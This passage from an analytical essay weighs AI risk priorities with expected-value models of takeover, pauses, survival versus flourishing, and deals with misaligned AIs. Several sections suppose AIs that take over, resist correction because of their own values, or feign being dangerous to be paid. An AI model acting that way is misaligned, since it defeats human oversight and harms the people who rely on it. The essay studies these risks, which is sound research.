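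A temporary slowdown is easier to justify than a permanent ban, because it requires only that safety would improve quickly enough to make up for the losses from waiting. The next table gives the slowest yearly improvement that justifies any delay. The middle column uses Bostrom's model without discounting, and the last column uses Binder's with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Current risk | Counting only living people | Counting everyone who could exist |
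|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% a year | 1.9% a year |
| 10% | 20% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 20% | 9% a year | 0.4% a year |
| 50% | 2.3% a year | 0.1% a year |

If the risk is 10%, an impartial evaluator should welcome a slowdown that lets researchers cut it by even a hundredth each year, which would bring it to 9.9% after the first year. Someone who counts only living people should welcome the slowdown only if the yearly cut is at least a fifth, which would bring the risk to 8% after the first year.

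Whether a slowdown would achieve either depends partly on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. Risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years, which is the best length of pause if the starting risk is 20% or 50%. If the starting risk is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years. These calculations use a 3% discount rate and assume that life after success is twice as good.

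If capable systems would otherwise be five years away, and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan in this model is to build them without delay and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on his guess that safety work speeds up sharply once the system exists. It also assumes that developers will pause and that they can keep the system contained while they do.

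He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers can launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, but testing doesn't help if the people in charge will launch regardless of the results. When the starting risk in the scenario above is unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years.

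Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might push the work into military projects if it exempted national security. An international ban could prevent that, but the countries enforcing it might cheat, fight over accusations of cheating, or build a system of control that outlasts the danger. He also suggests a more limited deal, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

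Binder's model can account for some of these dangers. If enforcing a pause added a 0.5% chance each year of a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction, the model's annual background risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would then fall from 38 years to 21.

A pause might also become permanent by accident. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 10%, with G at 1 and M at 0. Building now is worth 0.8, and building after the pause is worth 0.9. If S is 0, as it nearly is on the linear view, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below 11%. If S is 0.5, the threshold rises to 25%, because never building would lose less.

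## Deciding which risks to work on

Most people who fund or do work on AI risk have little say over whether anyone builds superintelligence. They can only make small changes to the expected value of the future, which is (1 − p)G + pM if somebody builds it. They can do this by improving p, G or M.

- Cutting the chance of takeover by d gains d(G − M), because some futures that would have been takeovers become aligned ones.
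- Raising the value of aligned futures by e gains (1 − p)e.
- Raising the value of the futures that follow a takeover by e gains pe.

Suppose p is 0.2 and G is 0.1. If M is 0, a one-point cut in the chance of takeover gains 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If M is 0.08, it gains 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, a fifth as much. (It gains less still if some of the prevented takeovers become human ones.)

A funder might instead help prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone before superintelligence arrives. If nothing of value would follow the pandemic, a one-percentage-point cut in its probability gains a hundredth of the future's expected value, which is 0.08 if M is 0 and 0.096 if M is 0.08.

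| Project | Gain if M is 0 | Gain if M is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of takeover by one point | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Cut the chance of the pandemic by one point | 0.0008 | 0.00096 |
| Raise the value of aligned futures by 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Raise the value of takeover futures by 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Preventing takeover is worth more than preventing the pandemic when M is 0, but only about a fifth as much when M is 0.08. The two are worth the same when M is about 0.017, a sixth of G. So a funder who finds the two cuts in risk equally hard to achieve should prefer pandemic work even if she thinks misaligned AI would do only a fifth as well as humans.

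The bottom two rows depend heavily on p. If p were 0.9, raising the value of aligned futures by 0.01 would gain 0.001, while the same improvement to takeover futures would gain 0.009. People who expect a takeover therefore have the strongest reason to work on what happens after one.

### The room left for improvement

In the opening essay of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill argues for working on the third row. He treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers, a model that Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) sets out in more detail. "Surviving" (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible value.

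MacAskill illustrates the model with survival (S) at 80% and flourishing (F) at 10%, which are close to his own estimates. Raising S to 100% would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while raising F to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating every risk to survival.

The ratio rises to 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and falls to 9 if S is 50% and F is 10%. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill noted that if F is 10%, there is more to gain from flourishing as long as existential risk this century is below 90%. He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. If the risk were 99%, perfecting survival would gain 11 times as much as perfecting flourishing.

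In the model, a takeover counts as a failure to survive only if it destroys nearly all value. Suppose the whole 20% risk in MacAskill's example comes from takeover, and M is 0.08. Preventing every takeover would then add 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 instead of 0.02, and perfecting aligned futures would be worth 180 times as much. Someone who thinks M is close to G should count most takeovers under F rather than S.

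The model can also overstate the value of survival by treating S and F as independent. MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with the point that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly run, and so to have a worse future if it survives. Suppose half of all possible worlds are careful, with a 98% chance of survival and a future worth 0.15. The other half are reckless, with a 62% chance of survival and a future worth 0.02. Overall, S is still 80% and F is still about 10%. But most of the catastrophes happen in reckless worlds, so preventing all of them adds only 0.01 × 0.15 + 0.19 × 0.02 = 0.0053, about a quarter of the model's 0.02.

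Flourishing includes avoiding futures worse than an empty universe, though MacAskill mostly writes about making good futures better. In draft work he gives bads about four to ten times the weight of goods. He still suspects that making good futures better is more important than reducing s-risks, because he expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and because s-risks are hard to reduce. His conclusion depends heavily on how unlikely the worst futures are. If 1% of the futures in which humanity survives were worth −10, replacing them with empty ones would gain 0.8 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.08, four times as much as raising the chance of survival to 100%.

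### How hard each is to change

No budget could completely solve either problem, so the ratio of 36 doesn't settle where to spend money. Suppose a budget could raise S from 80% to 80.2%, which would raise S × F by 0.0002. To match that, the same budget would have to raise F from 10% to 10.025%. This is a smaller increase, but nobody knows how to tell whether a project has achieved it. MacAskill considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his view, so he puts the two kinds of work in the same range instead of ranking flourishing first.

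*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written discussion of the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. One participant pointed out that preventing extinction has many more potential allies, which makes the work easier but also makes it more likely that somebody else will do it.

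MacAskill agreed, and thought the second effect was stronger. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He didn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he took the sum as a sign of how much support governments could mobilise once the danger seemed real. By contrast, hardly anyone cares what happens to resources outside the solar system. Two readers objected that officials chose the $10 million figure for much smaller decisions, and that it is a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid extinction.

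MacAskill is optimistic about tractability mainly because of the history of AI safety. He was once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations to fund or work for. Research and new organisations changed that. The precedent is encouraging because people found useful work to do, but nobody yet knows how much that work has lowered the risk of takeover.

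### Whether futures are all or nothing

Improving the futures in which humanity survives would be pointless if nearly all of them were already near-best. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, uses the name Dichotomy for the underlying assumption that futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and that people can do nothing to move a future into the space between. If that were true, the only useful work would be moving probability from the low cluster to the high one, which is the aim of Maxipok.

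MacAskill and Assadi give an example of how Maxipok can go wrong without Dichotomy. In it, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse. If the future is otherwise worth 100, eliminating the risk gains 0.01 × 100 = 1, which they call existential impact. The loss of quality is a trajectory impact of −5. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it lowers expected value from 99 to 95.

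MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. One comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. One possible mechanism is economic. Suppose a person's utility is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Once she has spent 1,000 units on herself, another would add less utility than a unit spent on doing good, so she gives away the rest. If she has a billion units, she spends almost all of them on doing good, even though she cares about it only slightly.

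They reply that some people will have unlimited wants for other things, such as temples to their god. Wants with a natural limit can also become unlimited when many people share them. For example, someone who wants to be the richest person in the world is satisfied once she is, but if a thousand people want this, they can compete forever.

A second defence is that value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations come close to. The ceiling would have to be low enough for them to get there but high enough that the present world isn't already near it. MacAskill and Assadi also think that badness has no floor. They imagine a solar system full of beings in constant agony, and a technology that would either end everything painlessly or make the hell ten times larger. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below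 10%.

Suppose there is a limit to how good a future can be, which one happy solar system nearly reaches, but no limit to how bad it can be. Filling all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering could then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a future could lead someone with this view to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

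The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. Reports of ecstasy worth years of ordinary life support the claim, as does the survey of people's most intense experiences. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way.

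They also ask whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience physically possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. Preferring the guarantee implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best that people have now. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, so people may be unable to imagine how good experience could get.

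Even if the best use is a thousand times better than the rest, different groups could divide the universe. A civilisation whose members put 30% of their galaxies to the best use would achieve a little over 30% of the possible value, which falls in neither cluster. This seems to be the strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it shows that intermediate futures are possible even if values are fragile. It applies equally to takeovers by AIs with mixed goals.

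### Whether smaller improvements last

Maxipok could be true even if Dichotomy is false, provided that only existential catastrophes had permanent effects, but MacAskill and Assadi expect other events to have permanent effects too. An advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals hadn't changed. The distances between star systems may also make them easy to defend, so whoever settles them first could keep them. MacAskill and Assadi think such permanent arrangements are at least as likely to arise this century as extinction.

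The philosopher Andreas Mogensen was less sure in the symposium Tremlett hosted. He argued that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values or institutions may fade unless something locks them in soon. His gut reaction was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in.

One reader on the forum raised a different objection, that the paper refutes a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed. The reader argued that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than they would with another rule. Showing that better actions exist, on this view, doesn't help anyone find them. The reader also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent mistakes would lose more than 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes themselves.

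The weaker claim changes the conclusion about the world government. If its authoritarian control would destroy 95% of the future's value instead of 5%, Maxipok also implies rejecting it. MacAskill's own view that great futures are a narrow target gives this some support, because it implies that most ways of missing the target lose nearly all of the possible value. Part of the dispute is then about labels, since one side would call preventing a disappointing future "flourishing" and the other would call it "reducing existential risk". The two sides still disagree about whether moderate, permanent gains and losses are common enough to plan for.

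Another reader argued for Maxipok on practical grounds, saying that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

### If catastrophe is only postponed

The gain from preventing takeover is d(G − M) if humanity faces that danger only once. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a danger that returns every century. In his simplest model, which comes from Toby Ord, each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of catastrophe is r in every century, and a catastrophe ends all value. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%.

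Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f gains only fv, whatever the size of r. The cut lowers the risk by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v plus the value of the rest of the future, for a total of v/r. The product of the two is fv. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, as is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, a proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel.

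Thorstad assumes that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is instead an AI takeover, and the AI's future is worth C whenever it begins, the gain from cutting this century's risk is still fv, whatever the size of C. With a constant risk, a takeover will happen eventually, so preventing one this century gives people more time but only postpones the AI's future.

C does matter if humanity can reach safety. The next table covers a project that lowers this century's risk of takeover from 20% to 18%. The risk is 20% in each later century of the dangerous period and then drops to 0.1% a century, which makes the safe future worth 999v. The table assumes that catastrophes after the dangerous period leave nothing of value.

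| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if takeover leaves nothing | Gain if takeover leaves 500v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20v | 10v |
| 2 centuries | 16v | 8v |
| 20 centuries | 0.39v | 0.24v |
| Forever | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The top row again shows d(G − M), with G at 1,000v and d at 0.02. In the bottom row, preventing a takeover is worth a tenth of a century, whatever we assume the AI would do. So people who work hard to estimate M are implicitly assuming that the danger will end, and usually that it will end soon.

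Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad says they give little detail about how this would reduce the risk that much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from new technology, not consumption, and that governments have so far spent much too little on preventing catastrophe.

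He leaves aside the most important possibility here, which is that AI itself will end the danger. If an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from every later threat, the dangerous period might last only decades. A funder who doubts that it could should expect preventing takeover this century to be worth much less.

### Making a takeover less bad

MacAskill remarked in the symposium that almost nobody is interested in making a misaligned AI's future "somewhat-better" if it kills everyone. One way to do this is to build fail-safe measures against the worst outcomes. Another is to give AIs good values as a backup. Developers would still train an AI to accept correction, but they would also try to give it goals that would produce a decent future if it stopped doing so. The opening essay of *Better Futures* lists this among the promising areas for work.

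Suppose that p is 0.2, G is 0.1 and M is 0, and that the backup values would raise M to 0.02. The gain is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, the same as from cutting the chance of takeover by four percentage points. But an AI with strong values of its own may have more reason to resist correction, in which case the backup values would also raise p. If they raised it to 0.25, the gain would disappear, because 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08, the future's value without them.

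The training also has to work on the AIs that go on to take over. In the earlier example with humane and ruthless AIs, humane AIs carried out only about 26% of takeovers, so improving only their futures by 0.05 would raise M by just 0.013. And backup values that are almost right could produce a near miss.

Humans could also offer AIs a deal. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over if it tries, and expects nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a share of the reachable universe if it reveals its goals and doesn't try to take over. If the AI values resources linearly, it will want more than 20%. If its utility is the square root of its share, anything over 4% is enough, because √0.04 = 0.2.

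If a failed attempt would do no harm, and the AI would use its share just as it would use the whole universe, then humans gain (0.2 − s)(G − M) from a deal at the lowest share s that the AI would accept. If G is 0.1 and M is 0, the gain is 0.016 when the AI would accept 4%, and zero when it would accept no less than 20%. If M is 0.08 instead, the gain at 4% is only 0.0032. Deals are therefore most useful with AIs that have terrible plans for the universe but would accept a small share of it.

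Such a deal is difficult because neither side can easily trust the other. An AI can't take its developer to court, and humans would have little need to pay once the danger had passed. If the AI with square-root utility thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will pay, it needs an offer of 16%, and the gain to humans falls from 0.016 to 0.004. The AI may also suspect that the offer is a test. Humans, in turn, risk paying an AI that still plans a takeover, or an aligned AI that pretends to be dangerous to get paid.

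A more ambitious deal would work as insurance. Humans would promise AIs a tenth of the universe if alignment succeeded, and AIs would promise humans a tenth if they took over. On the linear view, humans lose on average if takeover is less likely than not, because they would be more likely to give up a tenth than to receive one. On a bounded view the deal looks excellent, since a tenth of the universe is worth nearly as much as all of it. With a 20% chance of takeover, the deal would raise the expected value of the future from about 0.8 to nearly 1. But nothing would force an AI that had taken over to keep its promise. The plan to reward merciful AIs from inside simulations is meant to solve that problem.

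### The 2025 forum debate

The symposium was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which the Effective Altruism Forum ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users voted on whether extra effort would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely or by improving the futures in which "we" survive.

The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed every human and carried on, that would count as survival. MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, most alignment work was an attempt to improve the future rather than to prevent extinction. Tremlett added that he didn't mean to count a world with only unconscious AIs as survival. Whether a takeover counted as extinction then depended on whether the AI was conscious, which is also an input to M.

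The definition greatly affected people's estimates. One participant put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, since he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave 1–5% for passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on AI, gave about 90% without one, because he thought AI successors probably wouldn't matter morally. People who gave the same answer in the final vote may have meant opposite things by it.

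MacAskill proposed replacing the question with four activities: ensuring there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. These correspond to the four projects in this section's first table, and separating them shows where M matters.

The participants also disagreed because they held different moral views. Michael St Jules doesn't think that creating happy people makes the world better, but he wants any people who will exist to have good lives. On his view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions alive now, while improving the future could help far more people. MacAskill objected that almost anything people do today changes who will be born, so there are no particular future people to help. St Jules answered that, on some person-affecting views, it is still better if a better-off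 person exists instead of a worse-off one.

Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described attempts to improve the long-term future as roughly "longterm power grabs" by people with certain values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. He thought such attempts would meet less resistance if they shifted power only in the distant future, since few people compete for power that far ahead.

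One forum user thought the whole debate was a mistake, because few projects predictably affect one side of the question and not the other, and because arguing in public about whether to prioritise extinction could put off allies. To illustrate the first complaint, suppose an international agreement on AI would lower the chance of takeover by half a percentage point and raise the value of aligned futures by 0.001. With the numbers used above, it gains 0.0005 + 0.0008 = 0.0013 if M is 0, and 0.0001 + 0.0008 = 0.0009 if M is 0.08. A funder comparing the agreement with doing nothing doesn't have to decide which value of M is right, because the agreement is better either way, but she does have to decide if the alternative is a project worth 0.001.
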